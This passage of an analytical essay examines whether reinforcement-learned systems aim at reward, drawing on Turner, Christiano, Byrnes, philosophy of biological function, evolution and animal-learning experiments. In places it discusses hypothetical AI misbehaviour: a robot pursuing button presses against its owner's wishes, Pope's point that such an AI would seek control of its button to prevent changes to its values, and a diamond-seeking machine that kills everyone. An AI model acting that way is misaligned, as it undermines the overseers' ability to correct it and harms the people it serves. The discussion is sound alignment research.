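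Turner argues that the idea that a robot would begin with thoughts such as "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it" needs some support before it deserves attention. He compares it to expecting a robot trained in a blue room to think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it," which would need support too.

Unlike wall colour, which a developer can change by repainting the room, reward is necessarily involved in every update that strengthens behaviour for earning reward. One could therefore argue that because we select systems for high reward, we get systems that pursue reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness, produced creatures that aim at it. He also points out that, as with the red doors in the mazes, selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always goes with it in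 training, so we cannot infer from it which of these things the agent will care about.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that reward and the task rarely match so well. Suppose the office robot goes through 1,000 trials, and in 20 of them the person presses the button only if the robot bins a letter. A robot that cares about a tidy office and recognises letters earns 980 presses, while one that works out what the person will press for earns all 1,000. Christiano considers better performance in training itself a strong reason to expect gradient descent to produce the second kind of robot, at least once the system understands enough about the world to predict presses.

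Turner thought this explained why such a robot should appear but not how it would. Updates can respond only to what a system does in its trials. A third robot, which bins both trash and letters and has no interest in the button, also earns 1,000 presses. If the only mistake involves letters, Christiano's argument gives no reason to prefer the robot that thinks about presses.

But the number of exceptions can grow. The person may also press the button for binned photographs, for a scarf she dislikes and for anything that blocks her view of the bin. A robot with no interest in presses would need a separate habit for each exception, whereas a robot that seeks presses only needs to predict what she will press for. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger when training is broad and its errors are varied. Turner partly concedes this in his essay. If a system must solve mazes and write sonnets,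 success at either task could strengthen an interest in reward, while skills specific to one task are strengthened only by that task. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the rewarded activities.

Christiano also doubted that a system must already think about reward before training can make it care about reward. GPT-3, an early large language model, started as random numbers, and gradient descent shaped it to represent something of what words mean. Gradient descent could presumably build an interest in reward too. Turner replied that a network learning to solve mazes has to distinguish exits from walls to move correctly, but does not need to represent where in a computer's memory the reward is stored. This reply is convincing for mazes but less so for a system whose work people grade, since knowing what graders like could help it choose almost every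 answer.

Turner has another reason for his prediction, which applies to systems that understand their own training. Suppose a robot already cares about putting trash away and realises that pressing its own button would make it care about the button. It would expect less trash to reach the bin as a result, so it has a reason not to press the button. In reply to Christiano, he described an agent that has learned to value raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. The agent could walk through a maze to reach a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, it may never enter the maze, and then training would never reinforce seeking blueberries.

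Critics found it odd that the agent can foresee how a reward would change it, yet is not motivated by the reward it foresees. A program that plans by predicting reward would pursue the blueberry. Turner's story works only if the agent chooses between plans using its learned values rather than its predictions of reward. It also assumes that, during training, those values form before the agent becomes interested in reward.

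Even if the story is right, the button's owner still has some reason to worry. In a remark included as a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. Pope classes this as seeking power, not reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* also concedes that most people, unless very hungry, would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner is unsure how pleasure relates to reward in the brain, so the example proves little. But he does expect intelligent systems to acquire some weaker, secondary values about reward, and he predicts only that these will not be their main values.

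Steven Byrnes proposed replacing "won't" with "won't necessarily". He argued that if reward and task completion occur together in an agent's early experience, the agent might come to want to complete the task, to get the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. The policy gradient supports Byrnes's weaker claim. Turner's stronger prediction depends on what a network represents early in training, which trials it encounters and which values form first, and none of these follows from the fact that reward is a multiplier.

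### Which learners the argument covers

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the essay limiting its argument to model-free policy gradient methods. A model-free method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without learning to predict their consequences. His examples were REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm close to the simple update described here, and PPO, a later refinement widely used to train language models.

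The restriction excludes learners that plan with a model of the world. If a program predicts the total reward from each available plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction, predicted reward is its target by design. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could fully implement, works roughly like this. Turner grants that AIXI maximizes reward but doubts that any system trained in practice will come to resemble it.

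AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is harder to classify. It searches through possible moves and evaluates the resulting positions with a network trained to predict who will win. Critics of Turner argue that reward is AlphaZero's target, because a long enough search corrects the network's errors and approaches the true result. They point out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make a win more secure. Turner maintains that a search guided by learned evaluations need not aim at the reward signal, and could aim at something that accompanied it in training, such as winning. Sacrificing a piece is evidence against capturing pieces as the target, but it doesn't show whether the target is winning or reward, because in these games the program is rewarded for winning.

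A model-free method, which does no planning, can also produce a policy that responds to reward. If only the left of two levers gives reward, a network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever and the network gets no more updates, it keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. Suppose a second network receives a running record of its own choices and the rewards that followed, and is trained with the same algorithm while the reward switches back and forth. After training, with its parameters fixed, this network responds to a switch by pulling the old lever a few times, getting no reward, and changing to the other.

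This does not quite make the second network a reward optimizer by Turner's test, because pulling levers involves no task apart from getting reward. Systems with access to past rewards also do not always use them. The agent that followed an expert through coloured spheres could observe its penalties but kept following. Still, the two-lever example shows that what a policy responds to depends on the network's inputs and the variety of its training, as well as on the type of algorithm.

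Language models trained with PPO fall within Turner's restriction, but his reasoning fits them less well. His essay says that he had not yet tried to analyse what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about rewards, graders and examinations. In the small robot, the weight on "expects a button press" stayed at zero because the feature itself was zero. A pretrained model may begin with the corresponding feature well above zero, and the first updates could then strengthen it, though experiments would have to show whether they do.

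### From "not a goal" to "not a failed copy"

The argument about proxies draws on Turner's claims but does not depend on his prediction. A failed copy requires an original that somebody or something was trying to reproduce. The policy-gradient update is not an attempt to reproduce the reward function, because it does not compare the network's values with that function. It uses only how much reward followed an action. This would be true even if a robot did come to pursue button presses. The same rule would have strengthened that robot's interest in presses and the other robot's response to blue walls, so neither would be a more faithful copy in the sense of being the update's target.

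Even if reward does not set a learner's goal, we can still compare a learned value with reward. Proxy alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires only that a system's own objective correlated with the training objective during training. Turner himself makes such comparisons. In his second essay, he describes people's care for their families as an "inner alignment failure" relative to the reward circuitry in their brains, and he is glad of it. The comparison is consistent with his argument because he does not think that people ought to have valued reward instead.

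His argument therefore rules out one reading of "proxy", on which the learner was supposed to adopt the reward as its goal but adopted an inferior version. The learner can still be judged by what its designer intended. Someone whose robot put her letters in the bin can still complain that it does not do what she wanted, and the button presses matter to her complaint only as part of what caused the robot's behavior.

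## Three things a learned value could be measured against

The owner who finds her letters in the bin compares the robot's habit with what she wanted from it. Someone who studies learning might compare the habit with whatever made training strengthen it, such as the button presses that followed. If the robot has aims of its own, we could also compare the habit with those aims, which it may serve well or badly. "Proxy" means something different in each comparison, and the argument that reward only shapes a learner applies differently to each.

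### What the designer intended

Turner objects to treating reward as the learner's goal, but he readily uses "proxy" when measuring a learned value against the designer's intention. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how a developer might train a machine to care about diamonds. Its network already has a concept of diamonds from pretraining, and it has learned to move about by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The developer then rewards it for going near diamonds. Turner worries that it will learn a "spurious proxy" such as going to gems, to shiny objects or to objects in general, since all of these earn reward when diamonds are the only things to approach.

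Turner's remedy is to put other objects in the diamond's place and penalize the machine for approaching them. "Approach if there is a diamond" then becomes one of the few simple rules that separate the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. If the developer accidentally rewards the machine while it is turning away from a wall, the update slightly strengthens turning away from walls, which Turner thinks does little harm if it happens rarely. Judged by reward, turning away was a success on that occasion, but Turner calls the reward a false positive because the machine wasn't approaching a diamond.

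The machine in the story also acquires a weak interest in reward itself. Measured against diamonds, that interest is a proxy too, since it leads to diamonds only while someone rewards the machine for them. So by the designer's standard, coming to want reward is one way a learner can go wrong.

This is consistent with the shaping argument, because the developer can want diamonds whatever effect reward has on the learner. The developer's goal can also serve as the standard even if it is a bad goal. Turner's machine ends up killing everyone, which he accepts for the sake of the story because the developer was training only for diamonds.

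Some designers want the learner to get high reward. An engineer testing a new algorithm on an Atari game wants a high score, and the score is the reward. If the trained program keeps collecting an item on later levels, where it no longer adds points, the engineer can reasonably call that habit a proxy for reward. Reward is the standard here because the engineer wants it, whether or not reward is the program's goal.

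A designer can also want one result but intend the learner to value something else. Suppose the owner wants the office tidy at six o'clock, but the robot's memory covers only a few minutes, so it can't connect its morning work with the state of the room in the evening. A robot that simply likes putting each piece of rubbish in the bin may leave the office tidier than one that tries to make the room tidy at six. If the owner chooses the simpler goal for that reason, it is a proxy for the result she wants and also what she intended the robot to care about.

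### What training selected for

Many people in machine learning would say that reward is the goal by definition. They can appeal to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines this claim in detail. Textbooks similarly advise designers to use reward to convey what they want the machine to achieve and to leave the method to the machine, so a chess program should earn reward for winning and nothing for capturing pieces. Some in the field have reservations about the hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

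Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between them. They show that a reward function can express the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, for example, that the ranking cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. The fifth concerns what happens to a preference between two histories when the same step comes before both. If all five hold, there is a reward function r and a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that

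u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is a single step (one observation and one action), h is the history that follows it, and u measures how good a history is.

Some ordinary wishes fail the test. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a robot to announce closing time exactly once, so that one announcement is better than none and better than two. If the shop looks the same each time, every announcement is the same step t. An empty history is worth 0, so one announcement, worth r(t), must be worth more than 0. Two announcements are worth r(t) + γ(t) · r(t), which cannot be less than r(t). No reward function of this form can express what the shopkeeper wants unless the observations record whether the robot has already spoken.

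The theorem applies both when the preferences are the agent's own and when they belong to a designer training a separate agent. It establishes that a suitable reward function exists, but not what a network trained on that function will come to care about, including whether it will share the designer's goal.

"Goal" has two meanings here. It can mean a target state, something in the world that an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. It can also mean a success metric, a measure of how good states are, such as the value that the brain's reward signal conveys when someone eats the ice cream. Someone could agree with Turner that trained systems seldom have reward as a target state and still hold that reward is their success metric.

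The main argument for this is that a learner that keeps learning has to decide when to leave what works and try something new. Suppose a robot gets 3 button presses an hour in the kitchen and has 10 hours left. An unexplored corridor is equally likely to yield 8 presses an hour or none. Staying in the kitchen yields 30 presses. Trying the corridor for an hour and then working in the better place yields either 80 or 27, which averages 53.5. To compare these options, the robot needs a scale on which both places have a value.

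However, a learner can explore without making the comparison. A robot trained by policy gradients sometimes goes down the corridor only because its network gives that movement a small probability. Only the learning algorithm uses the reward, and nothing uses it once updates stop. In this case, the success metric is part of the training process, and a learned value falls short of that metric only in the sense that the value would have scored badly if training had continued.

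Philosophers of biology have tried to explain how a history could set a standard that something later fails to meet. Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through him, but that is not its function. Most later theories therefore define an item's function as the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured items of its type. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is why animals have the gland. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that theories which leave out history cannot deal properly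 with such broken items.

Learning can provide the history too. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory with the example of a bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. An internal state that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking, partly because of that correlation. Dretske called this kind of history a structuring cause. The pellet in front of the bird triggers today's peck, whereas past meals explain why pellets trigger pecks at all. Reward, as Turner describes it, is a structuring cause of what a trained network does. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about shaping and still say that the robot's grabbing has a function, since on these theories the shaping gives it one.

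Butlin goes further and attributes a goal to the whole system. On his account, a system has a goal if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs lead to later situations and to reward. One of his examples is Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from each action a in each situation s, and corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

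where R is the immediate reward, γ is again a discount, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and the best action there. Suppose the robot must open a cupboard to reach the bin, and that opening it earns nothing. Once the robot has learned that dropping a cup in the bin is worth 1, and if γ is 0.9, the correction for opening the cupboard is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The robot comes to open the cupboard because of what opening it leads to. Training an image classifier involves nothing like this. The algorithm compares each answer with the correct label and ignores whatever comes next, so Butlin holds that the classifier has a function but no goal.

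On this account, the robot's goal is greater reward. This need not contradict Turner, because Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act purposefully rather than habitually. Goals in his sense also depend on a system's history, which makes them poor guides to behaviour. Suppose an engineer trains a second network to copy every output of the robot's network, using recorded examples and no reward. Butlin would say that the copy is not an agent and has no goal, even though both networks would do the same thing in front of a bare blue wall.

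It is harder to say which of a habit's effects its history makes its function. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, whether it is a fly or an airgun pellet. Selection might have favoured this reflex because it caught flies, because it caught food or because it caught small dark moving things, since these occurred together where frogs evolved. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error if the reflex's function is to catch flies, but not if its function is to catch small dark moving things. This indeterminacy is a prominent objection to theories that derive the content of mental states from functions, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* is one of many attempts to answer it.

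Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", the subject of *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, rules out some candidates. If a sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and the smallest balls are all green, the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because colour makes no difference to what falls through. Similarly, the blue wall was not why the person pressed the button, so training didn't select grabbing for happening near blue walls, even if that is where it happened.

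The distinction doesn't help with effects that form a chain. The robot's grabbing habit put a cup in the bin, the person saw it and pressed the button, and the training program received a 1 and changed the network. Each step helped preserve the habit. The frog's reflex likewise put a small dark thing in its mouth and a fly in its stomach, and eventually led to more frogs in the pond.

There is a case for choosing reward from the robot's chain, since a press would have strengthened the habit even without any rubbish, while binning rubbish unseen would not. But the same reasoning would take us one step further, to the change in the network, and it would be odd to say that the function of picking up cups is to change the robot's parameters. Butlin's account suggests a reason to stop at reward. Learning algorithms have functions of their own because people design them, and people designed this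 one to increase reward. That is reasonable, but it relies on what the designers wanted, and the owner who uses their algorithm wants reward to increase only because she wants a tidy office.

A learned value, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, can be a proxy for reward in this sense even if reward was never the learner's aim. But that alone is no reason to object to the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of such theories regard functional norms as descriptive, so nothing about what ought to happen follows from a function alone. Even if training selected grabbing because it earned presses, it does not follow that the robot should earn more of them.

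### What the learner itself aims at

Suppose one machine wants diamonds and looks for sparkle to find them, while another wants things that sparkle. Both pick up diamonds, but if they learn that a sparkling stone is glass, the first puts it down and the second keeps it. The first machine uses sparkle as a stand-in for diamonds, which can mislead it. The second has made no mistake, given what it wants, though a developer who wanted diamonds would call its value a proxy.

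This is the only use of "proxy" that implies an error on the learner's part, and the shaping argument applies here. A liking for tidy floors would be the robot's own proxy for reward only if the robot aimed at reward and pursued tidy floors as a way of getting it. Training by reward doesn't guarantee that. Some systems may still turn out to aim at reward, and the description would be correct for them.

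*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a view of people and other animals on which a learner might also be wrong about value without aiming at reward. De Font-Reaulx starts from a puzzle about theories that model the mind as a reinforcement learner, which give reward two roles. Reward is a simple signal that updates what we value, like the innate response to sugar, and it is also what we are ultimately trying to get. If we are trying to get the signal, people pursue science and love only for the sake of signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, the theories can't easily explain how people acquired those goals, because learning them would already require something to aim at.

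De Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. The mind estimates this quantity and tries to obtain it. He compares this to vision, where light on the retina updates our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

A small calculation shows what this changes. Suppose a learner is undecided between two hypotheses, that value lies in sweetness and that it lies in nourishment, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It eats a doughnut and receives a pleasant signal. Say that the signal had a probability of 0.9 if value lies in sweetness and 0.6 if it lies in nourishment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that value lies in sweetness rises to

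(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Now suppose an electrode produced the signal and the learner knows it. The signal was then equally likely on either hypothesis, so the probability stays at 0.5. De Font-Reaulx compares such a signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. He concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not stimulate its own reward signal, because it would be misleading itself about what it wants.

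On this view, a learned value can be a proxy in the full sense. Someone's fondness for doughnuts is a fallible estimate of basic value, and it can fall when they read how many calories doughnuts contain. The shaping argument doesn't affect this view, because the view doesn't depend on reward being the aim. The view also doesn't imply that learners will correct their errors. De Font-Reaulx notes that standard learning rules converge on the right values only under certain conditions. They won't converge on them if, for example, basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

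It is less clear what the learner would be wrong about. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of it accurate. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and points out that we can explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy. But if nothing is holy, it's hard to see what would make Kurt's estimate of one ritual more accurate than his estimate of another, or what a signal could mislead him about.

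The view also applies only to learners that represent value as something to estimate. The robot with two weights, one for trash and one for blue walls, doesn't do this. A developer could build a robot that estimated what its owner wants, using button presses as evidence. If that robot binned a letter, it would be making a mistake by its own standard as well as hers, and her complaint would give it a reason to change its behaviour.

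### Which standard the bounded-learner argument uses

The argument assumes that feedback matches the goal only imperfectly. If the goal is reward, that assumption is false, because in reinforcement learning the feedback is the reward. A proponent could drop the assumption and rely only on the learner's limits, but the rats of Hanoi and the other cases of bad measures would then be irrelevant to the conclusion.

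If the goal is the learner's own, the premise can be true. For example, a taste for sugar can mislead someone who wants nourishment. But then the learner must already have the goal, and imperfect feedback would give it bad estimates and unreliable rules of thumb, which it has a reason to correct. The argument is meant to show that learners end up with different goals.

The word "proxy" fits best when a learned value is measured against the designer's intention. Feedback often fails to match what designers want, and a learner can sensibly be said to have acquired something simpler that correlated with their intention during training. But the premise about limited capacity is weaker than it looks. Caring about diamonds is not too complicated for a large network, and Turner's machine has the concept of a diamond before its first reward. If such a machine comes to like shiny objects, it is probably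 because its training never separated them from diamonds. Capacity matters more when designers want something as hard to spell out as a well-run office.

So the argument doesn't have to assume that reward was the learner's goal. When Yudkowsky and Soares contrast being genuinely helpful with getting people to say so, they compare both with what the designers want. But it is easy to confuse the standards, as happens when "the goal" changes meaning between the first two premises. The table applies the three standards to robots that went through the 1,000 trials described earlier, in which the person pressed the button for a binned letter 20 times.

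| What the robot values | Compared with what the owner wants | Compared with the presses that training selected for | By the robot's own lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in the bin and letters left alone | Matches | Misses 20 presses | No error |
| Button presses | Bins letters when it expects a press | Matches | No error |
| Light, crumpled things in the bin | Bins crumpled letters | Misses presses for flat letters | No error |
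| Rubbish in the bin, using crumpledness to recognize it | Bins crumpled letters | Misses presses for flat letters | Wrong about crumpled letters |

Confusing the columns leads to bad predictions. Someone who assumes the robot's aim is the button presses that training selected for will expect a cleverer robot to lose interest in rubbish and pursue presses. Someone who assumes its aim is what the owner wanted will expect a cleverer robot to notice that it is binning letters and stop. Neither prediction follows if the robot values light, crumpled things. It could understand what the owner wanted and what she had pressed the button for, and still want to put the letter in the bin.

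## Evolution, animals and people as test cases

Supporters of the bounded-learner argument often point to living examples. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception. The brain rewards sweetness, yet people give up sugar. For each example, we need to know what the standard is and whether the learner ever aimed at it.

### Genetic fitness

Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the number of copies of a gene that reach the next generation, both through a carrier's own offspring and through relatives it helps to reproduce. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue posted online, sets out the usual argument. Humans evolved under pressure to maximize inclusive genetic fitness, but they don't try to maximize it. On this argument, the one process known to have created general intelligence produced creatures with a different target from its own.

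The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* says that natural selection favoured only fitness but failed to pass this single focus on to the minds it produced. That description makes human desires sound like bad copies of an original. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* avoids this suggestion by saying that organisms carry out adaptations, now in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. A taste for sugar could spread because it kept people fed, without resembling the idea of fitness.

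Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, goes further and denies that natural selection optimizes for fitness. He imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. He has 100, and their colour depends mainly on one gene with a light and a dark version. Of these, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds the ones that look pale enough, which are all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, or 36, 36 and 8 moths. If each contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the next generation receives

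light copies: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

dark copies: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600.

The original moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. Sotala was selecting for paleness, and these numbers measure how strongly he favoured it. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness.

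The same arithmetic applies when birds do the selecting. Dark moths spread in England's soot-blackened cities because birds found them harder to see, and pale moths returned when the pollution fell. Biologists can say that selection raised average fitness in both cases, but it favoured opposite colours. Sotala concludes that we should expect human minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as caring for children, rather than fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports the first part of his case. It examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

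This closely parallels the argument about reward. A commenter on Sotala's post made the connection, calling reward "a measure of update strength" because it multiplies the size of each change to a network. But a training program receives the reward before it changes the network, so the reward helps to cause the change. Biologists calculate fitness afterwards, from which moths survived and bred, so the score has no effect on which moths birds eat. The objection to calling fitness a target is therefore, if anything, stronger than the objection about reward.

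Another commenter, leogao, accepted most of Sotala's facts but thought the breeding example misleading. A breeder can choose a colour arbitrarily, and that choice determines the fitness of each version of the gene. In the wild, a colour spreads only if it helps moths survive and reproduce in their existing surroundings. On this view, survival and reproduction are closer than any colour to what natural selection optimizes for. Leogao compared this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training may reward a tactic early on and stop rewarding it once opponents learn to defend against it, but the program is trying to win throughout.

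Leogao's description has the advantage of predicting which colour of moth will spread when the soot clears, but it doesn't mean that moths or people aim for inclusive fitness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that idea only in the 1960s, so for most of history nobody could have had it as a goal.

Sotala also denies that contraception broke a simple link between desire and reproduction. Sex alone was never enough to leave descendants, because a neglected baby dies, and some foraging peoples limit their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala thinks people evolved separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and have always weighed these against other desires. He cites a survey in which 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them.

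A critic replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is so dangerous and physically demanding. The critic added that a man could father hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with less effort than many men put into video games, but hardly any do. Sotala answered that sperm banks didn't exist when human desires evolved, so selection never favoured donating to them. The two points are compatible. Men who pass up an easy and well-known way to have hundreds of children are not aiming at fitness, but this doesn't mean that they lost or distorted an aim their ancestors had.

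Sotala does accept a more modest claim, that the process that produced a desire can't guarantee that the desire will keep having the same results when conditions change. Leogao gives the example of disease. People have presumably always feared it, but for most of history they couldn't eradicate one. When they eradicated smallpox with vaccines, an old desire led to behaviour that no ancestor had shown. This supports the last premise of the bounded-learner argument, that two things can stop occurring together after a learner has come to value one of them, and it doesn't require fitness to have been anyone's goal.

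*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* also separates a claim about people from a claim about machines. The first is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. The second, which it calls more controversial, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. In the second claim, the standard is what people want from the AI, and fitness is only a comparison. The comparison also depends on which organisms we consider. In a later discussion, *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, one side points out that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

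### What a rat works for

Experimenters can use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal is working for the food it was trained with. They train the animal to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, usually while the lever is out of reach. Then they let the animal press again without giving it any food. They withhold the food because a rat that received nauseating pellets during the test could learn from them to stop pressing. If the rat receives no pellets and still presses less than it would have if the food had not been made unattractive, it must connect pressing with that food and no longer want it.

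In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then paired one kind with an injection that made the rats ill, so that some rats developed an aversion to the earned pellets and others to the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain a difference between them. In a later test without food, the rats averse to the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

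In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before he devalued the pellets. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats with 100 presses, but the rats with 500 pressed about as often as rats whose pellets he had not devalued. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. The habit resembles the behaviour that a policy-gradient update produces in a robot. Past pellets strengthened the pressing, but whether the rat now wants pellets no longer affects it.

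This effect of extra training has been hard to find in people. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with more days of practice kept pressing for it. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce stronger habits through longer training, two of which were attempts to repeat that experiment. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) describes a preregistered study by four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed people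 were, but that needs a separate test.

Time pressure may be part of the explanation. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a key for each of several symbols, and then changed some of the pairings. When participants had to answer very quickly, they often pressed the old key, but with slightly more time they chose the new one. They still had the old habit, but could override it if they had time to think.

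Rats don't always form habits after long training. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), in *Choice and contingency in the development of behavioral autonomy during instrumental conditioning*, found that rats trained on two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. So the same animal can act from habit in one situation and for an outcome in another, and the number of rewards it has received does not determine which.

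Outcome devaluation also leaves open whether a goal-directed rat wants the food or the signal that the food produces in its brain. Suppose a rat wants only the signal and presses the lever because it expects the pellets to produce that signal. Once pellets make the rat ill, it will expect less of the signal and press less. The table compares what we would expect from three rats.

| What controls the pressing | After an aversion to the earned pellets | After an aversion to the free pellets |
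|---|---|---|
| A habit that past pellets strengthened | Continues | Continues |
| A desire for the earned pellets | Falls | Continues |
| A desire for the internal signal that the earned pellets produce | Falls | Continues |

The last two rows are identical. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to produce the signal without the food. Olds and Milner came close in 1954, when they let rats press a lever that sent a small electric current into their brains, and some rats pressed it again and again. But the current might simply have strengthened the movement that came before it, as a reward does in a policy-gradient update. It doesn't follow that the rats were trying to get the signal. (Researchers now use a similar approach with language models, changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes.)

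### Human values and the brain's reward

People are a better test case than evolution in two respects. Natural selection produced human minds once, whereas billions of people have each developed values from a slightly different brain and upbringing. People also learn through gradual changes to a network of neurons, which is closer to machine learning than selection on genes is. However, people have similar reward systems, so we can learn less from them about what would happen with a very different one.

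Turner and Pope developed an account of this process called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, illustrates it with a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, these thoughts make another visit more likely. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard. The person comes to value the friendship, although the reward was for something much simpler, perhaps the sight of a smile.

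On this account the value doesn't copy the reward circuitry. Someone who values a friendship may sit with the friend in hospital for a week without seeing a smile. Calling that value a proxy for smiles would be true only in the sense that smiles helped produce it.

But Turner has also described human values in general as "inner alignment failures" on the human reward system. This is awkward because the phrase belongs to the framing he criticises. He can use it as shorthand for a mismatch between values and reward, but "failure" also suggests that people were meant to pursue reward, and nobody designed the brain's reward system with that aim.

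Turner concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza, which also complicates the account. If pleasure is the brain's reward, most people behave like "reward optimizers" about pizza, as *Reward is not the optimization target* defines the term. They may not behave this way about everything. Parents choosing between their child's safety and the happy but false belief that the child is safe would presumably choose safety. The same person could therefore want some things for the pleasure they bring and other things for their own sake.

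Pleasure may also differ from the signal that drives learning. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains. The rats still licked their lips at a sweet taste, as if they liked it, but made no effort to get food. Many researchers think dopamine carries the brain's reward signal, and if it does, choosing pleasure is not the same as choosing reward.

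Steven Byrnes gives reward a larger continuing role in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, which includes the cortex, and a largely inborn part, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The inborn part sends rewards for things like sweetness, warmth and some social experiences. The learning part estimates how rewarding each plan or thought will be, and the brain tends to keep thoughts with high estimates and drop the rest. If someone takes up skiing and enjoys it, the learning part comes to give the idea of skiing a high estimate, and the person wants to ski. If skiing stops being enjoyable, the estimate falls, and the desire eventually fades too.

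The brain uses its estimates of reward to choose, which makes it more like a planner with a model of the world than like the policy-gradient methods that Turner's argument covers. Still, the estimate is attached to skiing, and the person need not think about reward at all. Byrnes expects that people will often want the good feeling too, since it reliably accompanies the things they enjoy, but usually as one desire among many.

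The philosopher Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives reward an even larger role. He calls the reward function an agent's "North Star" and says it determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. If the function rewards cheese and not grapes, he argues, the agent could choose grapes over cheese only by accident or through ignorance. He leaves open whether humans are agents of this kind.

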